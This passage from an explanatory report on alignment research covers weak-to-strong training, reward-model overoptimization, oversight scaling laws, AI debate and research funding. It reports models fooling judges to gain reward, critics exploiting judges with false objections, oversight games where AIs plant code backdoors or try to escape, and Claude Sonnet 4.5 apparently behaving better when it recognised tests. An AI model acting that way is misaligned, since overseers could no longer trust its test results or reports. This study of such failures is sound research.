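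The experiments used three kinds of task. The language tasks were 22 standard datasets, converted to yes-or-no questions. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best move. In reward modelling, the model learned to predict which of two replies a person would prefer. Developers use reward models to train assistants like ChatGPT.

| Task | PGR with plain training | As the student grows | What helped |
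| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises | Rewarding confident predictions |
| Chess puzzles | From near zero with the smallest supervisors to above 40% for small gaps | Falls | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Roughly constant | First training the student to write the replies |

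As students outgrew their supervisors, the premise appeared to get truer on language tasks but falser on chess, so a team that tested only one of these could have drawn the opposite conclusion from a team that tested the other. Reward modelling is the closest of the three to how developers align models in practice, and plain training did worst there. The extra training on replies added 10 to 20 percentage points to the performance gap recovered (PGR). Also stopping training at the best moment brought PGR to 30–40%, but choosing that moment required the correct answers, which nobody would have for a superhuman model.

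A test on small models can wrongly rule out a method that helps larger ones. The confidence term described earlier did slightly worse than plain training for small students but produced large gains when the student was much bigger than its supervisor, so a team without access to large models would reasonably have dropped it.

Burns and colleagues also looked at whether students copy their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, students often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the training data, because they were starting to fit the errors. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which is encouraging for the premise.

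PGR becomes noisier as the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling shrinks. If each accuracy in the formula has a standard error of 1 point and the true PGR is 0.5, the PGR has a standard error of about 0.06 when the gap is 20 points and 0.4 when it is 3 points. PGR can also rise while the student falls further below the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5 and the student is 10 points short. If a larger student with the same supervisor scores 76% and its ceiling is 90%, the PGR rises to 0.53, but the student is 14 points short.

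Burns and colleagues listed several differences between their experiments and the real problem. Besides the two mentioned earlier (the models had read plenty of human-level text, and future models may find it easier to imitate people), they noted that weak models may make different kinds of mistakes from humans and that nobody knows how superhuman models will be built. None of these is a difference in size, so adding larger models of the same kind to the sweep wouldn't remove them. To begin addressing the models' exposure to human-level text, they used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise newer vision models that had learned from images without labels. The students still did much better than AlexNet. They also suggested having third-grade children supervise today's strongest models.

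### What later work found

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested whether the effect holds when the data changes. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that plain weak-to-strong training often fails in this case and can leave the student worse than its supervisors. A student worse than its supervisors has a PGR below zero, which contradicts the core assumption as stated earlier. Their method, which learns how much weight to give each of several weak supervisors, beat the alternatives by over 30% on unfamiliar data.

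*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) applies a similar test to reward models, training them on one set of human preferences and testing them on another with different prompts and rules for judging. It argues that accuracy on the original data isn't enough to show that a student has learned what people want. To address this, it proposes limiting how far training moves the student's internal representations.

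Theoretical work has found limits too. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the supervisor has to be accurate and well calibrated, and that too much training makes the student fit the supervisor's errors, which Burns and colleagues had also seen. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its framework, brief training on weak labels doesn't reliably converge on the right answer. Its proposed alternative works better in theory but is impractical.

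In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticizes a stronger model's answers instead of labelling examples. The stronger model's revised answers are better on both reasoning and alignment tasks, though poor criticisms reduce the benefit.

The automated researchers described earlier had the most impressive result, recovering 97% of the gap. Anthropic reports that two human researchers had reached only 23% in seven days on the same problem. But the agents' result comes from a single pair of models, a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, so it can't show whether the premise gets truer or falser as models grow. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says in its headline that the results then vanished in production. The agents found their improvement by repeatedly optimising one score on one pair of models, so it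 is especially worth checking on a larger pair before anyone builds on it.

### Reward-model overoptimization

Burns and colleagues also asked whether a reward model trained on weak labels would remain reliable when developers trained another model to score well on it. A reward model is only a proxy for what people want, so optimizing hard for its score may eventually make the other model's replies worse.

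Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with ordinary reward models. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "gold" scores instead. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on preference labels from the gold model. Then they optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the gold score.

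One way to optimise is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ replies and the reward model picks its favourite. The other is reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues measured how far the outputs had moved from the original model's by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

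where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted for each reward model. The gold score rises at first and later falls. For best-of-$n$, it peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so halving $\beta$ would double both the safe amount of optimisation and the benefit from it.

The fall is a worse outcome than in the simple version of Goodhart's law described earlier, where true quality keeps rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues point out that a fall must have some other cause.

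The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, a KL of about 6, then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, a KL of about 10. The formula predicted the results well. This was a proper test of extrapolation, but over the amount of optimisation rather than model size.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also varied model size. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and larger reward models gave higher gold scores. The premise that a learned reward can stand in for human judgement therefore seems to get truer with size, although optimising too hard still does harm. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

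The trends didn't hold for very small datasets or models. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to learn from, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues also left out two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters because they were near chance and off the trend. That was reasonable, but a team should write such a rule in advance, for example by excluding any model that scores below 55% on a yes-or-no task, because dropping points that don't fit will make any trend look clean.

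*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also describes methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of preference data. Gao and colleagues also used a language model in place of a human, so the constants may be quite different for real people.

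### When the overseen model outgrows its overseer

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, swept the gap between overseer and overseen directly. They had 14 language models play games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. From the results they gave each model an Elo rating in each role, as chess players have. If the overseer is rated $E_G$ and its opponent $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

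$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

They then related each model's rating in a game to its general ability $g$, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. Their proposed relation has three parts:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + a\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

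Below $g_1$, a model is too weak to play, and extra ability makes no difference. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, its skill rises linearly with slope $a$. Above $g_2$, it already plays as well as possible. All three parts of this curve appeared in a simple counting game. For the more realistic games, the researchers used only the parts the data supported.

| Game | Overseer's job | As general ability rises | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
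| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | Both sides improve, the overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which side is right | The judge improves, the debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Both sides improve, the attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | The overseer improves, the AI hardly does | 9.4% |

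The figure for debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guessed would get 50%.

The last column already allows for help from intermediate models, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, until the chain reaches the much stronger model. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game at equal general ability, and that skill rises point for point with ability. Direct oversight of a model 400 points more capable then succeeds half the time. With one intermediate model, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both steps succeed 58% of the time. With three intermediate models, each step succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time.

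Engels and colleagues found that success generally fell as the gap grew. The exact percentages for a gap of 400 points are less certain, because their 14 models scored between 1,103 and 1,377 on Chatbot Arena, a span of only 274 points. They had to assume that the straight lines continue beyond the gaps they observed.

A slope can also measure something other than its name suggests. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, and the working ones were no harder to spot. The steep slope therefore reflects coding skill more than deception, and it may level off once nearly every backdoor works. The models were also playing roles assigned by their prompts, and a model that wanted to escape might behave differently.

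### Abrupt changes, real and apparent

Extrapolation fails if an ability appears suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and says that nobody would have predicted such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models.

Some of these jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and an answer counts only if all ten are right. As accuracy on each step rises, the score hardly moves and then shoots up:

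| Accuracy on each step | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ten steps right | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in 2023. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that they found mostly smooth trends when they replotted claimed jumps with continuous measures, but accepted that some jumps could be real.

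*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the argument on two sets of multiple-choice exams. Accuracy jumped once a model's loss fell below a certain level, and so did the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, a continuous measure. So using a continuous measure removes some jumps but not all.

A team should probably plot both a continuous measure and the pass rate. The continuous measure can show progress while the pass rate is still near zero. But the pass rate may be closer to what matters for safety, since a ten-step sabotage plan may do no damage unless the AI completes every step.

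Trends in ordinary benchmark scores can also be hard to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped, was too noisy to interpret or showed no trend.

Small changes to the experiment altered some of these trends. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell as models grew in one study but improved cleanly in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study seemed to find no trend because its models were too similar in loss. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers must check for a trend in their own setting before relying on one.

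Better forecasting methods help somewhat. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to predict accuracy from earlier results and reports an average error of 1.99 percentage points on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. The 3.56-point error is nearly as large as the 4-point advantage at 10 billion parameters in the invented example, although some of it would cancel out if it affected both the method and its baseline.

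### Which premises a small sweep can test

A small sweep works best when every model in it can do the task to some extent, the team knows the right answers, and the premise is about how well something works. Suitable questions include whether sparse autoencoders lose less information in larger models, whether a student recovers more or less of the performance gap as it outgrows its supervisor, and how much optimisation a reward model can withstand. A consistent trend over three or four sizes is useful evidence about the next size up. If performance falls to the minimum useful level within the tested range, the team has a good reason to stop.

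Premises about behaviour that needs a minimum level of ability are much harder to test with small models. A model can't behave differently during a test if it can't recognise tests, so a sweep of small models would find no such behaviour at any size. Extending that flat trend to a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was good at recognising tests, would wrongly predict that it behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. The team can measure the required ability separately. The flat trend is more informative if the small models can recognise tests and still don't behave differently during them, but if they can't, it is no evidence about models that can.

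A sweep also can't test a premise that depends on something all its models share. Every student in the GPT-4 family had been trained on human text, so comparing them couldn't show how a model would do without that advantage. The AlexNet experiment was more useful here because it changed how the student had been trained.

A team can test a premise about people by varying the human judges' expertise, or the knowledge gap between the judges and the AI, and looking for a trend. Varying model size doesn't test such a premise, and a sweep that replaces the judges with language models can only show how language models judge.

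## Reading the result: a false premise, a bad implementation or a bad test

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment can never test a hypothesis in isolation. A prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as how the instruments behave, so when it fails, the physicist learns only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to knowledge in general, and philosophers now call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

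In an alignment experiment, the main auxiliary assumptions are that the implementation works and that the test measures what the team thinks it measures. Suppose the test succeeds only if the premise and all of these assumptions are true. Let $p$ be the probability of the premise before the test, and $q$ the probability that every auxiliary assumption holds. If the two are independent, a failure leaves the premise with probability

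$$\Pr(\text{premise} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p\,(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

If a team is 60% confident in the premise and gives its auxiliary assumptions a 40% chance of holding, a failed experiment lowers its confidence in the premise only to 47%, so it learns little. If the team had checked those assumptions well enough to put $q$ at 95%, the same failure would lower its confidence to 7%.

First attempts at a new method usually have a low $q$ because, as Steinhardt warned, one attempt covers only a tiny share of the ways to implement an idea. If only one implementation in a thousand works, a single failed attempt barely changes the 60%. Steinhardt recommends asking why each attempt failed. He once spent months on several approaches before noticing that they all failed for the same reason, although he had enough data to see this within a couple of weeks.

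### Debate looked like a failure in 2022

Early experiments on debate used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations from the story. 194 online workers then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They saw either the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with both the quotations and the arguments. The quotations made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

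Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues suspected that the arguments were unhelpful because neither writer had answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they added counter-arguments, picked the 16 best judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes per judgement, but the arguments still didn't help.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of question but didn't let the judge read the story. The debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, could reveal short, verified quotations, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were more accurate with human debaters than with human consultants,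 by 10 percentage points, but debate had no advantage when GPT-4 filled both roles.

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a large gain from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The judge again could not see the story. For their main results, they had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive.

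Judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. This is some of the best evidence for Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, although the models had been trained to be honest, which might have made them poor liars.

| Study | Who argued | Who judged | With debate | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
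| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | People who could see the story | 72% | 75% with quotations only |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People who couldn't | 84% | 74% with a consultant |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People who couldn't | 78% | 80% with a consultant |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People who couldn't | 88% | 78% with a consultant, 60% unaided |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Models that couldn't | 76% | 54% with a consultant, 48% unaided |

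### What had changed

At least three things changed between the 2022 studies and the later ones, so debate's better results in the later studies in this table may not be due only to researchers implementing it properly.

A judge who can't read the story will benefit from anybody who shows them the relevant lines, so part of debate's gain may come from finding evidence rather than from argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage.

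The baseline for debate also changed. In 2022 it was a judge who saw the same quotations without any arguments. In the later studies it was a judge advised by a consultant whom the researchers had told to mislead the judge half the time, which is much easier to beat. Showing the judge both sides' quotations without the arguments would be a better baseline for the later studies too.

The debaters also got better. GPT-4 in the 2023 study quoted the story less than half as densely as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Michael and colleagues suspected that they might not have worked hard enough on its prompt. The later success with GPT-4-Turbo suggests that they were right and the implementation was at fault.

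Parrish and colleagues first favoured too little back-and-forth as the explanation, but this has held up less well. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. Elasky and colleagues saw no measurable change when they removed the rebuttals from their debates.

### The record since then

In 2024 Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images, using weak models to judge stronger ones. Debate again beat consultancy when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). But Elasky and colleagues summarise the gains as smaller than those in the hidden-story experiments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models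 Do Not* reports that debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had no private information.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem. One model solved a programming or logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. No model had to defend an answer it would have rejected, so the consultancy baseline was fairer than in earlier work.

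Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the improvement came from judges no longer accepting wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and once the critic had spoken, the judge checked the solutions much less and just summarised the objection. The researchers say themselves that five pairings can't establish a general law, but their explanation is easy to test on a new pair of models before anyone relies on it.

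The newest evidence on human judges is encouraging but weak. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, non-experts read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about obscure scientific topics, such as mirror life. About half of them started with a false belief. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would put the 95% interval for their final accuracy at about 48% to 68%. That range includes the 50% expected from guessing between two statements.

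Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop wasn't quite statistically significant.

All of these experiments measure whether debate helps a judge, but the original proposal was to train models with it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) did this on mathematics problems. A Gemini model learned to write solutions that a weaker Gemini model, acting as judge, would accept. Without a critic, the stronger model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to fool the judge. When the same model also played a critic who attacked the solutions, the judge stayed about as reliable as before. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

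This success depended on limiting critiques to at most 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, and because the judge favoured length, the critic soon won almost every time. A team that had run only this version would have seen debate training fail and might have blamed the premise.

In another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, solutions improved, but the critic did learn to exploit the judge with false objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in that experiment had nearly mastered its problems before training began, so it had little left to learn about solving them or criticising solutions.

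The evidence supports the core assumption of debate only when the debaters know or notice something that the judge doesn't and the judge checks what they say. There is less evidence about the harder cases that the agenda is meant for. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that experiments like those of 2024 used protocols close to the original one. Those experiments didn't test newer protocols such as prover-estimator debate.

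### A perfect score that was too good

A false auxiliary assumption can also make a test succeed when the premise is false. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0% rate of misaligned behaviour would have been good evidence that Anthropic's training had worked if the model had behaved the same way in tests as in ordinary use. But the rate rose to about 8% when researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, which suggests that it behaved differently when it knew it was being tested.

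How much a clean test record tells us about a model depends on how often the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a badly behaved model misbehaves in 8% of the scenarios it doesn't recognise as tests, and never misbehaves in the ones it does recognise. If it recognises none of them, its chance of a clean record over 100 scenarios is about 1 in 4,000, so a clean record is very strong evidence of good behaviour. If it recognises 95% of them, its chance of a clean record is 67%, so the same result is almost no evidence of good behaviour.

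The 8% comes from tests designed to tempt the model, so it isn't an estimate of how often the model misbehaves with real users. The true rate on those tests could be higher, since the suppression only partly solved the problem. It could also be lower if changing the activations disturbed the model in other ways. Researchers can check for this disturbance with a null control that subtracts random vectors of the same size.

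### Positive controls

A positive control, the opposite of a null control, is a rerun in which the effect should appear. If it doesn't, the team has found a fault in the test and learned nothing yet about the premise.

Parrish and colleagues had a positive control, though they didn't call it one. The quotations they supplied raised the workers' accuracy, so the workers could use help and the experiment could detect the improvement. This makes it harder to blame the null result on inattentive workers or too little time. But the control couldn't show whether the arguments were good, because a positive control only checks the assumptions it shares with the real test.

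The human debates of Michael and colleagues served as a positive control for the debates with GPT-4. Human debaters gave a clear benefit under the same rules and on the same questions, so GPT-4 was probably the reason the AI debates did not. That conclusion is uncertain, because there were only 87 AI debates and 76 AI consultancies. The 95% interval for the difference runs from debate being about 15 points worse than consultancy to 11 points better, so GPT-4 debates could have helped judges as much as human debates did without the experiment detecting it.

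The obvious positive control for a test of misaligned behaviour is a model known to be misaligned. AISI recommends building such models, for example with poisoned training data or by steering their activations, to see whether alignment methods can remove the bad behaviour. Developers could use the same models to check their tests. If a test gives a deliberately misaligned model a score of 0%, then a 0% for another model isn't evidence that it behaves well. The control would have to be as good at recognising tests as the model being tested, or the check would miss the problem that Anthropic ran into.

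Different tests of the same premise also help, because they are less likely to share a faulty assumption. With the figures from the start of this section, three independent failures would lower the probability that the premise is true from 60% to 24%, even though each test had only a 40% chance of being sound. If all three relied on the same broken component, the probability would stay at 47%.

### How many rescue attempts to allow

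After a failure, somebody will nearly always suggest changing an auxiliary assumption and trying again. This can be the right thing to do. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier blamed an unseen planet and calculated its position, and in 1846 observers found Neptune near that position. He later explained Mercury's odd orbit in the same way, by a planet he called Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. Einstein showed in 1915 that Mercury's orbit differed from the prediction because Newton's theory was wrong.

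Both proposals were reasonable because they gave observers something new to look for. A rescue attempt in alignment research should do the same by naming the assumption the team now thinks is false and predicting what will happen once it is fixed. Parrish and colleagues met this standard when they blamed the missing rebuttals. Their explanation could be tested, and the next experiment showed that it was wrong.

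A team can estimate how many attempts to allow. In the running example, if each new attempt again has a 40% chance of being sound, the probability that the premise is true falls to 35% after the second failure, 24% after the third and 16% after the fourth. A team with a threshold of 20% would therefore allow three rescue attempts.

In practice people try the most promising fix first, so later fixes are less likely to work and each failure is weaker evidence against the premise. If the 40% halves with every attempt, the probability that the premise is true never falls below about 37%, however many fixes the team tries. A team that waits for the evidence to end the project could wait forever. But by the fifth attempt the chance of success is only about 1%, so the team should stop because the next attempt isn't worth the effort. The plan therefore has to include the limit on attempts, along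 with the kill criterion, before the first result.

A strict limit of one rescue would have ended the debate agenda in October 2022, a year before its first clear success, if the agenda had depended on the QuALITY experiments. It makes more sense to apply the limit to a particular design, such as short written arguments for judges who can look at the text. Researchers should abandon the whole agenda only if several designs fail or they have a reason to expect every design to fail.

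A reason why an approach can't work is more useful than another failed run. Steinhardt doesn't accept "this doesn't seem like it will work" as a reason to rule out an idea. When he feels pessimistic about an approach, he tries to show that it can't work, and if he fails, he often ends up more optimistic. The proof by Farquhar and colleagues about contrast-consistent search is a good example of such a reason, because it shows a flaw in the formula itself that better tuning wouldn't remove.

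### How Google DeepMind's team read its own result

The Google DeepMind team that tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) took several of these precautions. Its linear probe was a positive control for the data and the activations. The probe scored almost perfectly, which showed that a simple method could find the information about harmful intent, so the fault had to lie with the SAEs or with the premise behind them.

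Smith and colleagues then tried to repair the SAEs. Fine-tuning them on real conversations closed only part of the gap. Resetting some of the directions before fine-tuning, in case the old ones were too fixed to capture anything new, made no significant difference, and neither did adding the probe's training prompts to the SAE's data.

After this result, the team waited for similar failures from other groups before changing course. That was sensible, but the studies weren't as independent as their variety of tasks suggests. Two of the main studies, by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, relied largely on SAEs released by Google DeepMind, so a flaw in those SAEs could have affected both.

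Smith and colleagues didn't claim to have a reason to rule out every SAE, which may be why they lowered the priority of the work instead of declaring the premise false. They said they could return to it if there were an important and tractable research direction or significant progress on the core problems. They saw Matryoshka SAEs as a hopeful sign, because this small change to the training objective seemed to help with some known flaws. They recommended that anyone continuing the work pick one known flaw, work out its cause, and check whether a change fixes it.

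### Stopping, repairing or redirecting

A failed test leaves a team with roughly these options:

| Decision | When to choose it |
| --- | --- |
| Repair | The positive control failed, or the team can name a faulty assumption and predict what fixing it will change, and it has attempts left |
| Redirect | The method fails at the planned job, but part of it works, or it works under conditions that are still useful |
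| Stop | The positive control succeeded and different tests agree, and either the reason for the failure covers every reasonable implementation or the attempts have run out |

The team should consider repair first, because a broken test can't justify either of the other decisions. The word limit in debate training was one such repair. It took little effort, addressed a cause the researchers could see in the transcripts, and could be checked in the next run.

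Redirecting means keeping the goal and changing the approach. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the goal of helping a weak judge supervise stronger models, but has the models cooperate to reduce their disagreement to a few points that the judge can check. It reports that this improved the judge's accuracy by 12.9% on average. Elasky and colleagues suggest a smaller change, keeping the critic but dropping the rebuttals, because one independent critique gave most of the benefit with less compute.

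When a team stops because it has run out of attempts, the premise may still be true. The team should write down what would make it reopen the work, as Smith and colleagues did, and look again if rival approaches to the same problem also fail. Those failures would suggest the problem is harder than expected, which would make the first failure weaker evidence against the abandoned approach.

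## Grants paid in stages

Whether a team stops, repairs or redirects its work also depends on its funder. A funder that has already committed three years of funding has little to gain from a decisive test, and the team has a good reason to avoid one. With a staged grant, the funder makes a small first award to pay for the test. Reviewers compare the result with milestones that both sides agreed on beforehand, and the funder then decides whether to make a larger award.

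Suppose ten teams each want £2 million for an agenda, and three of the ten core assumptions are true. Funding all ten costs £20 million, or £6.7 million for each agenda with a true assumption. The funder could instead give each team £100,000 for a test that true assumptions pass 90% of the time and false ones 20% of the time, then give £2 million only to the teams that pass. On average, 4.1 teams pass, and 2.7 of them have a true assumption. The total cost falls to £9.2 million, or £3.4 million for each funded agenda with a true assumption, but the funder rejects an average of 0.3 agendas whose assumptions are true.

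Most of this saving disappears if the test is easy to pass. If teams choose tests that false assumptions pass 60% of the time, 6.9 teams on average get the large award and the cost rises to £5.5 million per true assumption.

### What the milestones measure

A milestone can record that a team produced something, or it can test whether the premise is true. Here is how the two might look for some of the agendas in this report and for software with mathematical proofs of its security:

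| Agenda | Output milestone | Premise milestone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | Release SAEs for every layer of a model | Find out whether SAE probes beat linear probes on unfamiliar prompts |
| Debate | Publish 500 debates | Find out whether judges do better with the arguments than with the quotations alone |
| Weak-to-strong training | Release code for a new training method | Find out whether the student still beats its supervisor on a new kind of data |
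| Verified software | Deliver a firewall with a machine-checked proof | Find out whether attackers break it less often than a well-tested ordinary firewall |

A team could meet every output milestone in this table even if its premise were false. Output milestones are still useful because they show that the team did the work, and a public funder has to account for its money. But a team may miss a premise milestone through no fault of its own, so a funder could sensibly pay the first award in full for a properly run test, whatever the result, and let the result determine the size of the next award.

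### ARIA's £18 million award

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body that funds ambitious research, began its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme with a plan to get useful work out of AI systems too dangerous to deploy directly. Experts would write a mathematical model of a system such as a power grid, and a specification of what counts as safe. A powerful AI, locked in a secure environment, would design a controller for the grid and write a proof that the controller met the specification. People would use the controller only after a trusted program had checked the proof.

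Technical Area 2 of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was to supply the machine learning, mostly by adapting existing frontier models. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the April call for its first phase, offered £1 million in total to up to five teams of one or two people for three and a half months. One organisation would then receive £18 million to do the research until the end of 2027.

The first phase's deliverable was a full proposal for the second phase, not a test of the premise. Teams that hadn't taken part in the first phase could also apply for the second. ARIA's second *Safeguarded AI* call (June 2025) allowed up to 10 pages on technical questions and up to 40 on matters such as governance, security and recruitment. Applicants also needed pledges of at least £3.6 million from other funders. ARIA said it used two phases partly to reduce the risk of the large award. A more careful proposal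 reduces the risk of choosing a badly prepared team, but it doesn't show whether the approach will work.

Two of the technical questions came closer to a test. Applicants had to propose a measure for each of their four research objectives and report how well off-the-shelf tools already did on it. They also had to predict how the measures would change over two years through their own work and general progress in AI. For example, a team might predict that by the end of 2027 off-the-shelf models would write correct proofs for 70% of its test problems and its own system would do so for 75%, in which case it would be requesting £18 million for an expected gain of five percentage points.

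### Why ARIA cancelled it

ARIA never made the £18 million award. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, programme director David Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had also exceeded his expectations. He now thought many of the capabilities the programme needed would soon arrive "by default", so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable than when the programme started.

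Shortly before the 1 October application deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably select nobody. It hadn't occurred to him that he could abandon the process so late. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

So ARIA stopped because of outside events, not because of the stage gate. Dalrymple didn't mention anything the first-phase teams had found, and ARIA ended the process before choosing a winner. But the staging made it much easier to stop. ARIA had committed about £1 million by then. If it had made the large award in April, it would have had to close or redirect an organisation with staff, a board and other funders, possibly one founded just for this work.

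ARIA had also warned applicants in the first call that it might fund nobody. Without that warning, Dalrymple might have felt obliged to pick the best of the proposals. Independent reviewers probably wouldn't have prevented this, because they would have been comparing proposals when the problem was that the whole call had lost much of its purpose. A funder could check for this at every review by asking whether it would launch the same programme today.

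The staging had drawbacks as well. The planned start of the research was nine months after the first call opened, a long wait for a programme that changed course because AI was moving too fast. Applicants who hadn't won first-phase money may have written much of a 30-to-50-page proposal and sought £3.6 million in pledges at their own expense.

Dalrymple gave up the assumption that the work needed a dedicated team, but the cancellation doesn't show that the premise of Technical Area 2 was false. He could also turn out to be wrong about the team. If frontier models don't acquire the missing abilities in time, ARIA will have stopped an effort it needed. A written condition for cancelling would have made the decision easier to check later. For example, the programme could have committed in April to cancelling the large award if off-the-shelf models passed a stated score on its own test problems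 by September.

### What the revised programme assumes

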